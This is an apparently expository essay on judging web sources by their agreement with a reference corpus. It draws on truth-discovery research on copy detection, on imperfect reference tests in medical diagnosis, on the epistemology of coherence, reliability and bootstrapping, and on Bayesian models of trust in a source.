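| Always right | 90% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Copy of the reference | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With yes-or-no claims, a reference that is right less than half the time reverses the ranking of independent sources. If it is right exactly half the time, every source agrees with it 50 percent of the time and the score is useless. If a question has n possible wrong answers and mistakes are spread evenly among them, the ranking holds as long as the reference's accuracy is above 1/(n + 1), or about 9 percent for n = 10. Even a bad list of opening dates can then separate good websites about lighthouses from poor ones. But mistakes are often concentrated on one answer.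 If 80 percent of the sources that get a date wrong repeat the same popular error, two independent mistakes match at least 64 percent of the time, and the question behaves much like a yes-or-no one.

The ranking can also fail if the reference is better on some subjects than on others. If the reference is right 70 percent of the time on a subject, a flawless site about that subject agrees with it on 70 percent of yes-or-no claims. The flawless site therefore ranks below a site that is right only 80 percent of the time about a subject where the reference is right 90 percent of the time. A designer could correct for this with a separate r for each subject, but the result is sensitive to the value chosen. An agreement rate of 86 percent implies a reliability of 95 percent if r is 0.9, and 90 percent if r is 0.95.

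All these rates are long-run averages, but many sites have only a handful of checkable claims. With m claims, the measured agreement rate typically differs from the long-run rate by about √(a(1 − a)/m), its standard error. For yes-or-no claims, dividing this by 2r − 1 gives the standard error of the estimated reliability. For the source that is right 95 percent of the time, five claims give standard errors of 16 percentage points for agreement and 19 for reliability.

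Samples this small often rank sources in the wrong order. The source that is right 80 percent of the time matches the reference on all five claims with probability 0.74⁵, or 22 percent, while the source that never errs fails to match all five 41 percent of the time. Knowledge-Based Trust also required a minimum of five triples for a score. Reducing the standard error to 5 points for the 80 percent source would take about 120 claims.

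### How shared errors reveal copying

Independent sources share many true answers, because a question usually has only one, but they rarely give the same false answer. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, used this difference to calculate the probability that one source copies from another. They assumed that a copier copies a share c of its claims and that sources err at a rate ε on claims they make independently. The table uses c = 0.8, ε = 0.2 and n = 100, the values they chose for a test on bookstores.

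| The two sources give | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 0.64 | 0.77 | Multiplies them by 1.2 |
| The same false answer | 0.0004 | 0.16 | Multiplies them by 400 |
| Different answers | 0.36 | 0.07 | Divides them by 5 |

The probability of copying between two sites starts at 20 percent. It falls to 4 percent if the sites share eight true answers and differ on two, but rises to 99 percent if they share eight true answers and one false answer, and differ on only one.

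A shared true answer is even weaker evidence of copying when both sources are very accurate. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with US state capitals. When two sources that are right 99 percent of the time name the same four correct capitals, the probability that they are independent falls only from 0.80 to 0.79. Two poor sources share one correct capital and differ on another, but both give Atlantic City as the capital of New Jersey, New York City for New York and Miami for Florida. The probability that these two are independent is 0.00004.

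The calculation depends on knowing which answers are false, so Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava alternate between estimating which sources copy and estimating which answers are true. In their example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists, and two of the sources are careless copies of a third. A simple vote gets three employers wrong. The program at first estimates a 0.87 probability of copying between the two independent sources, because they share three answers. Once it has marked those answers as true, the probability drops to 0.18, while it stays at 0.97 or higher among the other three sources. The program gets four of the five employers right, and it gets the fifth right when it also takes the accuracy of each source into account.

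The method also worked on real data. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava applied it to the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for computer science books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple vote was right for 71 percent of the books. Weighting stores by their estimated accuracy raised this to 79 percent, discounting copies raised it to 83 percent, and doing both raised it to 87 percent. The benefit depends on how bad the copied data are. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) found two groups of stock-price sites that seemed to share their data. Keeping only one site from each group raised the accuracy of the most common answer from 90.8 to 92.3 percent. The gain was larger for flight data, where more of the copied sites were inaccurate.

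A system that treats a fixed reference as entirely true can't detect copies of that reference. If the reference is an encyclopedia, the system counts errors a site copied from it as shared true answers, which are almost no evidence of copying. To detect the copying, someone must first find errors in the encyclopedia. Suppose auditors find 20 wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. An independent source that is right 95 percent of the time would repeat about one of them, while a full copy would repeat all 20.

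This check needs one comparison per site, whereas looking for copying among all sites means comparing them in pairs. The 5.6 million websites that Knowledge-Based Trust scored would make about 16 trillion pairs. Li and colleagues made the search 100 to 1,000 times faster by starting with the answers most likely to be false and skipping pairs that share none of them. Their program handles thousands of sources in seconds, but Dong and colleagues described copy detection among billions of web sources as an open problem. Copying between two sites doesn't distort either site's agreement with a fixed reference, but it matters when a system counts the two sites as independent evidence for a claim.

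*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that looking for shared errors doesn't reveal copying from a good source, because there are few errors to share. Balakrishnan, Kambhampati and Jha, in *Assessing Relevance and Trust of the Deep Web Sources and Results*, developed a test that avoids this problem. They rank databases behind search forms, such as online film shops, by how well their answers agree with one another. For the query "Godfather", three films out of perhaps 10,000 are right. Two databases that each return one right film will return the same one a third of the time, while two that each return a wrong film will match about once in 10,000 times. Agreement is therefore good evidence of quality, unless the owner of a database has cloned it to raise its rank.

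Balakrishnan and colleagues look for clones by sending very broad queries such as "DVD", which have thousands of acceptable answers. Two unrelated databases are unlikely to put the same five answers at the top. The researchers measure how often they do, call this collusion, and multiply the agreement on ordinary queries by (1 − collusion). In a test with two copies of a million film records, the adjusted agreement was zero when both databases ranked the films identically, and it rose quickly once the rankings differed slightly. Since both databases held the same records throughout, the method detects copied rankings but would miss a database that copied the records and reordered them.

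A web system could look for similar signs of copying in choices that don't follow from the facts. If a lighthouse page gives the same 12 facts as the encyclopedia, in the same order, it is probably a copy even if all 12 are true.

### Claims that the reference doesn't cover

A copied claim is as reliable as the original, so a site that copies a good encyclopedia deserves a high score for what it copied. The trouble starts when a system applies that score to the site's other claims. If C is the coverage, s₁ the site's reliability on covered claims and s₂ its reliability on the rest, its overall reliability is

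C·s₁ + (1 − C)·s₂

Agreement with the reference is evidence only about s₁, the source's accuracy on the claims the reference covers. Suppose the reference covers 26 percent of a site's claims, the same share of Google's web triples that Freebase covered. If the site is right on 95 percent of its covered claims and 60 percent of the others, it is right on 69 percent overall. If we know only the 95 percent figure, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 25 to 99 percent.

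There are good reasons to expect s₁ and s₂ to differ. Covered facts are already written down, so a careless site can look them up, while uncovered facts often take original work. But a source can also be more accurate on uncovered facts. For example, a lighthouse enthusiast may be careless about the populations of nearby towns, which the encyclopedia lists, and meticulous about lighthouse keepers, whom it omits. According to *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), a source is probably a partial copier if its accuracy on the items it shares with another source differs greatly from its accuracy on the rest. A system with only one reference can't measure accuracy on the rest without a second reference or human checkers.

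A source's reliability also varies by subject, which the DART method takes into account. Balakrishnan and colleagues calculated separate scores for cameras, books, films and music across 1,440 sources. These scores improved search results more than a single score per source did for every subject except books, where the difference was not significant. But they judged the results by relevance to the query and did not repeat their tests of trustworthiness, so this is only indirect evidence about truth.

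A dishonest site can agree closely with the reference if it publishes many well-known facts and a few lies that the reference doesn't cover. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava simulated something similar, without a fixed reference. They added groups of colluding sources to 25 ordinary ones and counted how many colluders it took to make the program accept a false answer. When the colluders copied everything from one another, even 1,000 failed, because the program detected the copying. But four were enough when the original colluder was right about everything else and the others copied only 80 percent of their claims. Getting five false answers accepted took more than 700 such colluders. A good record therefore offers the least protection against a source that lies only rarely, as a careful propagandist would.

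### Imperfect reference tests in medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a new diagnostic test against an older one that makes mistakes. They measure accuracy by *sensitivity*, the share of infected people who test positive, and *specificity*, the share of uninfected people who test negative.

*Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* (Limmathurotsakul, Jamsen and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the problem with 1,000 infected and 1,000 uninfected people. The old test finds only 600 of the infected people but never gives a false alarm. The new test has a sensitivity and specificity of 95 percent. The old test reports 1,400 people as uninfected, 400 of them wrongly. The new test is negative for 970 of these 1,400, so its specificity appears to be only 69 percent when measured against the old test. Most of its apparent false alarms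 are infections that the old test missed. The two tests agree on 77 percent of people. Since the old test is right 80 percent of the time, the formula for yes-or-no claims gives the new test's true accuracy, s = (0.77 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.95.

Doctors usually confirm melioidosis, an often fatal bacterial infection, by culture, which means growing the bacterium from a patient's blood or other samples. Limmathurotsakul and colleagues reanalysed the results of culture and four antibody tests for 320 patients at a hospital in northeast Thailand. Culture was positive for 119 patients, or 37 percent. Judged against culture, the best antibody test, an ELISA, had a specificity of 73 percent, and its positive results were right 65 percent of the time. When the team allowed for errors in culture, they estimated that culture found only 60 percent of infections and that 62 percent of the patients had the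 disease. They also estimated that the ELISA's specificity was 98 percent and that its positive results were right 98 percent of the time.

Culture failed in much the same way as Freebase did with film casts. Its positive results were dependable, but it missed a lot, so a test that found more seemed to produce false positives. A single value of r doesn't distinguish wrong entries from missing ones, so a web system would do better to record separately how often the reference's entries are wrong and how often it lacks a true answer.

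If researchers already know the old test's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the new test's figures with formulas much like the one for s. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) applies one to a test for precancerous cells that doctors had compared with biopsies, which had a sensitivity of 74 percent and a specificity of 91 percent. The correction raised the estimate of the new test's sensitivity from 65 to 89 percent. In simulations, the formula worked well when the two tests made independent errors and failed when they tended to err on the same patients. It could also give impossible values when a disease was very rare or very common. To use such a formula, a web system would need an audit of its reference on each subject and a way to exclude copies.

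Limmathurotsakul and colleagues had no such figures for culture's sensitivity, so they used a *latent class model*, which estimates the error rates of several tests together. Five tests can produce 32 patterns of positive and negative results. The model estimates the infection rate and error rates that best explain how many patients showed each pattern. The first version assumed that the tests' errors were independent and predicted that 49 patients would test positive on all five, but 69 did. The team therefore allowed the antibody tests' errors to be correlated in infected patients. As a rough check, they looked at patients' later outcomes, which suggested that 48 to 74 percent had been infected. This range includes the model's estimate of 62 percent and excludes culture's 37 percent.

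The answer still depends on which tests are assumed to err together. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, tried several assumptions on the same patients and estimated the sensitivity of culture at 60 to 74 percent, with 67 percent in the model that fitted best. But their simulations showed that wrongly assuming independent errors was much better than wrongly assuming a perfect reference. A web system could use this approach if several sources answered the same questions, but it would have to stop treating its reference as fixed and estimate the reference's errors along with those of the other sources. This would be a form of mutual cross-checking and would have the same weakness to copying.

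Researchers can also combine several imperfect tests into one reference, using a rule they set in advance. *Of gastro and the gold standard*, a study of norovirus tests, counted a sample as positive if electron microscopy or both of two other tests found the virus. A web system could similarly accept a date if an official register gives it or two encyclopedias agree on it. The encyclopedias would have to be independent of each other and of the site under test. If an encyclopedia's editor took the date from the lighthouse site, the site's agreement with that encyclopedia would not show that the date is correct. For the same reason, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, recommends in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that researchers construct a reference independently of the new test's results.

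*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against rechecking only the cases where a new test and the reference disagree, because this gives biased results. On the web, the bias would be small for independent sources and would favour copies of the reference. If the reference is right 90 percent of the time, perfect rechecking of the disagreements raises the score of an independent source that is 80 percent accurate from 74 to 82 percent. A copy has no disagreements to recheck, so it keeps its score of 100 percent even though it is only 90 percent accurate.

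The FDA suggests applying the best available test to the disagreements and to a random sample of the agreements. Where no adequate reference exists, it tells researchers to report "percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity, because two tests can agree and both be wrong. The operators of a web system could pay people to check a random sample of matching claims against evidence from outside the reference, such as port records for a lighthouse. In 100 matching claims from a copy, the checkers would find about ten errors. They could also check a sample of claims that the reference doesn't cover, which would give the system direct evidence of s₂.

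## Does trust in a source rest on coherence or on reliability?

Philosophers disagree about what makes it reasonable to believe a report. Coherence theorists say it is reasonable when the report fits other claims we accept, and reliability theorists say it is reasonable when the report comes from a process that mostly produces truths. If a website says that a lighthouse opened in 1817, a coherence theorist asks whether the date fits what else we believe about the builder and the harbour. A reliability theorist asks how often the site gets dates right. Scoring a source against a reference corpus uses fit to estimate reliability, so the method has problems from both accounts.

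### The case for coherence

Coherentism is a theory of what justifies a belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains, most modern coherentists don't think that coherence makes a claim true. They are responding to a regress. Lucy believes she will pass tomorrow's exam because she has prepared well, but that reason is another belief, which needs a reason of its own. Laurence BonJour's 1985 answer runs roughly as follows:

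1. Every belief needs support from other beliefs.
2. A chain of reasons can't go on forever, and a chain that returns to its starting point supports nothing.
3. So support doesn't pass along a line from one belief to the next.
4. Instead, a whole system of beliefs is justified if its members support one another strongly enough, and a single belief is justified by its place in such a system.

C. I. Lewis gave an argument in 1946 that applies more directly to sources. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who tell the same story:

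1. No witness has influenced another.
2. A witness who isn't telling the truth could tell any of a very large number of stories.
3. False witnesses would therefore almost never tell the same story, while truthful ones would.
4. So if the witnesses agree, their story is probably true, even if none of them deserves much trust alone.

Knowledge-Based Trust relies on the same reasoning when it treats agreement between two careless websites as evidence.

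Lewis thought that each witness needs at least a little credibility to begin with. BonJour thought that independence was enough. The philosopher Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right if the dispute is put in terms of two conditions. Let A be the claim, and E₁ and E₂ the two reports of it:

- Conditional independence: P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A), and the same holds if A is false.
- No initial credibility: P(A | E₁) = P(A) and P(A | E₂) = P(A).

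It follows that P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A), so the two reports together provide no evidence for A, just as each provides none alone. Each report multiplies the odds of A by P(E | A)/P(E | not A). This factor is 1 for a report with no credibility, so any number of such reports leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose ten independent witnesses assert a claim with an initial probability of 1 percent. If each is twice as likely to assert it when it is true as when it is false, the odds rise by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and the probability becomes 91 percent. If each is equally likely to assert it in both cases, the probability stays at 1 percent.

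Some philosophers reject the conditions. William Roche reads BonJour as requiring only that a single report leave the claim's probability at 50 percent. But if the claim started at 1 percent, a report that raises it to 50 percent is strong evidence, so most people wouldn't say the witness has no credibility. Michael Huemer published an early version of the proof and later decided that he had defined both independence and lack of credibility wrongly. BonJour gradually moved away from coherentism.

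### The case for reliability

Alvin Goldman set out the reliability account, or reliabilism, in a 1979 paper called "What Is Justified Belief?". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes the argument, which has four steps:

1. How a belief came about matters. Arthur justifiably believes two things that together imply a third, but he comes to believe the third through wishful thinking. That belief fits his other beliefs perfectly and still isn't justified.
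2. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization produce unjustified beliefs, and these processes often lead to error.
3. Perception, memory and good reasoning produce justified beliefs, and these processes mostly lead to truth.
4. The best explanation is that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it.

Goldman left the required level of reliability vague, though it must be well above 50 percent.

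Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, points out that these examples don't settle the matter, because perception and good reasoning also tend to produce beliefs that the evidence supports. Beddor further argues that it would be strange if our aims of having true beliefs and having justified ones were unrelated. If justified beliefs come from reliable processes, then seeking justification is a way of getting at the truth. Coherence alone doesn't provide this link, because a coherent set of beliefs can be almost entirely false.

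Sanford Goldberg extends reliabilism to testimony. If an informant's way of forming a belief falls just short of the required standard, a listener who accepts the informant's word isn't justified either, even if the listener handled it properly. On this view, a language model that perfectly summarizes a carelessly researched website still gives its users poor grounds for belief.

Two imaginary cases suggest that justification and reliability can occur separately. BonJour's Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think that he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is unjustified, even though a reliable process produced it. In the second case, an evil demon gives people experiences just like ours, but almost everything they seem to perceive is an illusion. Many philosophers think these people's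 beliefs are justified, although their perception is unreliable. A search system is in Norman's position if it happens to depend on a reliable website but has no evidence about the site's record.

Goldman later suggested that people judge cases like clairvoyance using mental lists of good and bad ways to form beliefs. Clairvoyance resembles methods on most people's bad list. These lists work somewhat like an allowlist, except that people are supposed to build them from observed track records.

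Reliabilists also have to decide which process to measure. When Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree, the process could be vision or seeing trees in good light, and each has its own rate of success. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. A designer faces it when deciding whether to score a page, a site or an author, and whether to score each subject separately. Olsson suggests that ordinary people tend to settle on a middle level of description, as they do when they call an animal a dog rather than a labrador. That may explain how people talk about justification, but the most natural level isn't necessarily the one that best predicts errors.

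### Coherent fictions

According to the *isolation objection* to coherentism, coherence is a relation among claims, so it can't by itself show that any of them match the world. A novelist could write a keeper's diary, a harbour log and a bundle of letters that fit together but describe a lighthouse that never existed. According to the *alternative systems objection*, any coherent set of claims has equally coherent rivals that contradict it. If someone moved every date in an accurate history of a tower back by 54 years, so that 1871 became 1817, the history would be just as coherent. If coherence were enough to justify belief, it would be reasonable to believe either version.

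Most leading coherentists reply by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. Paul Thagard, for example, holds that descriptions of observations are somewhat acceptable on their own. This makes the theory a form of *weak foundationalism*, in which some claims start with a little credibility and coherence increases it. The reply answers the example of the novelist's papers, since nobody observed the tower, but accepting it means giving up the idea that coherence alone can justify beliefs.

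### Does more coherence make truth more likely?

Even a weak foundationalist might expect that, if two sets of reports come from equally good sources, the more coherent set is more likely to be true. Philosophers call a measure of coherence *truth conducive* if it has this property. Measures differ, and two well-known ones for a pair of claims are

overlap = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

Shogenji's measure = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

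Overlap is always 1 when two sources say exactly the same thing, but Tomoji Shogenji's measure is higher when they agree on something specific, such as a name, than on something vague.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no coherence measure based only on the probabilities of the claims is truth conducive. This holds even when each report makes its claim more probable, the reports are conditionally independent, all the sources are equally reliable, and the two sets of claims being compared have the same initial probability of being entirely true. They found pairs of three-claim sets for which the sources' reliability determines which set is more likely to be true. A measure based only on the claims' probabilities doesn't take reliability into account, so it ranks the two sets the same way at every level of reliability, and that ranking is wrong at some level.

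An invented example shows how this can happen. Let x be the chance that a source reports a claim if it is false, divided by the chance if it is true, so a lower x means a better source. Let a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the initial probabilities that none, one, two or three of the claims are false. Then

P(all true | reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three true | 10% | 10% |
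| Exactly one false | 20% | 0% |
| Exactly two false | 0% | 90% |
| All three false | 70% | 0% |
| All true, after reports from good sources (x = 0.1) | 83% | 92% |
| All true, after reports from poor sources (x = 0.5) | 35% | 31% |

Set 1 is more coherent by the overlap measure (0.33 against 0.10), and also by Shogenji's measure if each claim is equally likely to be the odd one out. It is also more likely to be true when the sources are poor, but less likely when they are good. Good sources seldom make two mistakes at once, so the main risk is a single false claim, which is possible only in Set 1.

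Olsson's 2005 result uses an even simpler case, in which two sources, again independent and individually credible, report the same claim. Olsson holds fixed the initial probability that a source is reliable, lets the claim's probability vary, and allows agreement to change how reliable the sources seem. Under these conditions, no coherence measure is both truth conducive and informative. A measure is informative if it doesn't give all such agreements the same score. In *The Impossibility of Coherence*, Olsson finds the two proofs logically unrelated.

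Suppose two websites name the same person as a lighthouse's last keeper. Each site has a 10 percent chance of being fully reliable, and otherwise picks a name at random from a list of equally likely candidates. The table shows how much the sites' agreement supports that name for different numbers of candidates.

| Candidates | Coherence (Shogenji) | Chance the name is right | Chance a given site is reliable |
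|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 60% | 11% |
| 10 | 10 | 33% | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 60% | 55% |

With two candidates, the name had a 50 percent chance of being right from the start. With 100, unreliable sites would hardly ever pick the same name by luck. Ten candidates give neither advantage, so as the number of candidates grows, the chance that the name is right falls and then rises, while Shogenji's measure only rises. The overlap measure is 1 in every row, so it doesn't distinguish these cases.

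The last column does rise with coherence. In *Reliability conducive measures of coherence* (2007), Olsson and Schubert propose that this is why coherence matters. They call a measure *reliability conducive* if more coherence means a higher probability that the sources are reliable. In the most basic case, Shogenji's measure and several related to a recipe by Igor Douven and Wouter Meijs meet this condition, while others don't or do so only trivially. Schubert later proved that no measure meets it in general.

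This limited result is coherence theory's best support for scoring sources by agreement. It also suggests that an independent match should count for more on an obscure keeper's name than on a yes-or-no question, although an agreement rate counts both equally.

The impossibility results rule out a guarantee that more coherent sets are more probable, but coherence may still be a useful guide to truth. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, more coherent sets were more probable in most cases for almost all the established measures of coherence. Schupbach showed that coherence is truth conducive under some other plausible choices of what to hold fixed. Olsson warns in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coherentism that holding enough things fixed makes coherence truth conducive by definition.

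### How could anyone know that a source is reliable?

To measure a source's track record, we need to know which of its claims were true. For that we need another source that we know is reliable. Philosophers call this ancient puzzle the *problem of the criterion*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* concludes that no fully satisfactory solution seems to exist.

In 2002, Stewart Cohen stated the principle behind the puzzle, that a source can give you knowledge only if you know the source is reliable. *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* observes that anyone who accepts this principle faces a version of the problem of the criterion. Reliabilists reject the principle. Beddor explains that on their view eyesight justifies beliefs if it is reliable, whether or not anyone has shown that it is. People can also justifiably believe that their eyesight is reliable if the process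 behind that belief, such as memory of past successes, is itself reliable.

Rejecting the principle seems to make knowledge of reliability too easy. In an example that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000, Roxanne drives a car with an accurate fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is accurate. She reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full". She can see this.
2. The tank is full. She believes this because of the gauge.
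3. So the gauge is right this time.
4. The same has happened on many other occasions, so the gauge is reliable.

Every step uses a reliable process, so the conclusion seems justified under reliabilism. But Roxanne never looked in the tank, and a broken gauge would have received the same perfect record. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Cohen pointed out that it is a problem for any theory that allows a source to justify beliefs before we have reason to think it reliable. James Van Cleve argues that theories that avoid the problem by rejecting such sources lead to widespread scepticism.

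A search system would be bootstrapping if it read in an encyclopedia that a tower opened in 1817, accepted the date, and then used it to mark the entry correct. After a thousand entries, the encyclopedia would have a perfect score. A designer could easily build a milder version by accident. A language model that learned from Wikipedia may catch some of Wikipedia's mistakes when grading it from parametric knowledge, but it will tend to miss the ones it learned there.

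Philosophers have several explanations of what Roxanne did wrong. One is that her investigation could never have counted against the gauge. Jonathan Weisberg instead objects to the feedback in her reasoning, in which she infers the fuel levels from the readings and then uses those levels to support the gauge more strongly than the readings alone could. Douven and Kelp reply in *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) that banning all such reasoning goes too far and that modest restrictions are enough. Barnett argues that the mistake comes earlier, because Roxanne shouldn't rely on a questionable gauge for anything, including the amount of fuel.

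For designers, the most useful of these ideas is that a test must be able to fail, because it is easy to apply. Barnett's view is more demanding. If it is right, designers with no independent reason to trust a reference shouldn't use it to judge websites at all.

### Where a fixed reference corpus fits

Foundationalists hold that some beliefs don't depend on others for support and that the rest of what we know is built on them. Descartes wanted these foundations to be self-evident. Other foundationalists allow experience to give a belief some support that later evidence can overturn.

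A system with a fixed reference corpus tests a website as a coherentist would, by checking whether it agrees with what the system already accepts. But a coherentist can resolve a conflict between two beliefs by giving up either one, whereas this system always counts the website as wrong when it conflicts with the corpus. The corpus therefore serves as a foundation. The system treats its claims, such as an encyclopedia's dates, as impossible to overturn, even though they are not self-evident and have only modest support that further evidence could defeat.

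The corpus needs some justification for this standing other than agreement, because it always agrees with itself. Citing the many trusted sites that match the corpus would repeat Roxanne's mistake, since the system trusts those sites only because they match. Agreement with other sites would be evidence if they were independent of the corpus and had some credibility of their own. But Olsson's proof about worthless witnesses shows that this credibility can't come from agreement alone.

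A designer therefore needs another kind of evidence, such as an audit against original records or knowledge of how the encyclopedia's editors check facts. Such evidence avoids bootstrapping, because the records can contradict the corpus. It doesn't solve the problem of the criterion, since a sceptic can still question the auditors' eyesight and the record-keepers' honesty.

### How a novice can choose between experts

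In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. A scientist can judge colleagues by how often their opinions match the scientist's own, which Philip Kitcher calls *calibration*, but a novice has no opinions on the subject firm enough to use. A system with a reference corpus can calibrate a website on the claims the corpus covers, but is in the same position as a novice on all other claims.

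Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

| Evidence | Does it depend on agreement? | Example for a lighthouse site |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | No | The site answers objections to its dates |
| Agreement from other experts | Yes | Other lighthouse sites give the same dates |
| Ratings and credentials | Yes | A historical society recommends the site |
| Interests and biases | No | The site's owner sells tours of the tower |
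| Track record | Only with facts that novices can check | The site's past announcements came true |

Goldman counts credentials as a form of agreement because established experts usually certify people who share their methods and accept what they regard as the basic facts of the field. A recommendation can therefore reflect a mistake that the whole profession makes.

The number of experts who agree may also be weak evidence that they are right. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence. A follower who sometimes thinks for himself also adds none if he accepts 80 percent of the guru's true claims and 80 percent of the false ones. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong. This test is more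 exact than asking whether one site copied another, because an editor who takes every claim from an encyclopedia but removes some of the false ones does add evidence.

Novices usually can't assess an expert's premises, but they can notice whether one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman regards this as a fallible sign of expertise and gives less weight to speed and polish, which good debaters can learn. Evidence of bias is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. That gap is a good reason to check who paid for a source, though it doesn't show which studies were wrong.

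Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. A novice who needs an expert can still check the expert's record, because some claims are hard to assess when the expert makes them but easy to assess later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can see whether the mechanic's repair worked. Such successes are rarely luck, since there are usually many possible answers.

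A lighthouse site that announces the date a light will go out makes a claim of this kind. The encyclopedia can't confirm it in advance, but people at the harbour will later see whether it was right. A record of such announcements is direct evidence of the site's reliability on claims outside the reference, which an agreement rate can't provide. It is weaker evidence about the site's history pages, because announcing a closure and researching an old opening date take different skills.

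Goldman argues that once novices have verified a few experts in this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts have trained or recommend. Agreement with the verified experts then becomes useful, because their success didn't depend on agreement. A reference corpus could similarly earn trust on subjects where its claims have held up.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It accepts that novices do badly when they try to settle a technical question themselves, but doubts that trying to pick the right expert will reliably give them better justified beliefs. Goldman also concedes that novices often can't check track records, as when a juror can't leave the courtroom to find out how often each expert witness has been right. A search engine that keeps dated copies of web pages can check more easily than the juror, because it can compare what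 a site announced with what happened afterwards.

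## How far should one disagreement lower trust in a source?

A search system often has to answer before it can check an announcement against later events. Suppose a website reports that a light has been shut down permanently, while the encyclopedia lists it as working. The system has to decide how likely the closure is and how much less to trust the site for reporting it. These decisions affect each other, because an improbable report suggests that the source is careless, but the report is more likely to be true if the source is good. Psychologists call raising trust in a source when it says what one already believes, and lowering trust when it doesn't, *expectation-based updating*.

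### A source that is either truthful or random

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, make both decisions in one calculation. They developed their model for scientific instruments, but it works equally well for witnesses or websites. It needs three numbers:

- h is the probability, before the report, that the claim is true.
- p is the probability that the source is truthful, which here means that it is always right.
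- a is the probability that a source that isn't truthful makes the claim anyway, whether or not it is true. (This is not the agreement rate of the earlier formulas.)

If the encyclopedia is right about 90 percent of such questions, the closure has a prior probability of h = 0.1. Let p and a both be 0.5. There are four possibilities:

| Source | Light | Probability beforehand | Chance of a report that it is out | Product |
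|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Out | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Truthful | Working | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | Out | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Random | Working | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 |

The products add up to 0.3. The source is truthful in 0.05 of that, so trust in it falls from 0.5 to 0.17. The light is out in 0.075 of it, so belief in the closure rises from 0.1 to 0.25. In general,

trust after the report = hp / (hp + a(1 − p))

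belief after the report = h(p + a(1 − p)) / (hp + a(1 − p))

Written in terms of odds, the first formula is simpler. A report multiplies the odds that the source is truthful by h/a, where h is the probability that the claim is true and a is the probability that a careless source would make it. Here h/a is 0.1/0.5, or one-fifth. Trust falls only when a is greater than h. For example, a site might name one of ten equally likely people as a tower's last keeper. If a careless site would pick one of those names at random, h and a are both 0.1 and trust doesn't change.

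More sources can reverse the loss of trust. With these numbers, each independent report triples the odds that the light is out:

| Independent sources reporting the closure | Belief in the closure | Trust in each source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 17% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 60% |

A filter that drops each source at its first disagreement would leave belief in the closure at 10 percent, even after a hundred sites reported it. The filter discards the first site's report along with the site, so the second site also contradicts a belief held at 90 percent, and the filter drops it too. Lowering trust in the first site is reasonable, but its report should still count as evidence.

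The table applies only to independent sources. If the second site copied the first, belief stays at 25 percent. If the first site checks the tower again and repeats its report, belief rises to 36 percent, assuming that a random source picks its answer independently each time. Two sources are therefore better than one here, but Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions. In one example, instruments have only a 20 percent chance of being truthful, and random ones give a positive result 20 percent of the time. Two positive results from the same instrument raise the probability of a hypothesis from 50 to 80 percent, while one from each of two instruments raises it to 77 percent. A random instrument would rarely give two positive results, so getting two is good evidence that the instrument isn't random.

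An odd report can be more believable than an ordinary one when several independent witnesses give it, as with the two sites that agreed on one of 100 possible keepers. Bovens and Hartmann analyse this "too odd not to be true" reasoning in *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of their book on Bayesian epistemology.

### Treating the reference as certain

A system that treats its reference corpus as certainly correct sets h to 0 for every claim that contradicts the corpus. The first formula then gives a source a trust of 0 after a single contradiction, whatever p was, and the second leaves belief in the claim at 0 however many sources report it. The source can't regain trust by agreeing with the corpus later, because each agreement only multiplies its odds of being truthful, which are already zero.

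An agreement rate penalizes the source less than ruling it out would, because it counts the disagreement as one error among many claims. However, it still gives the system no information about the light.

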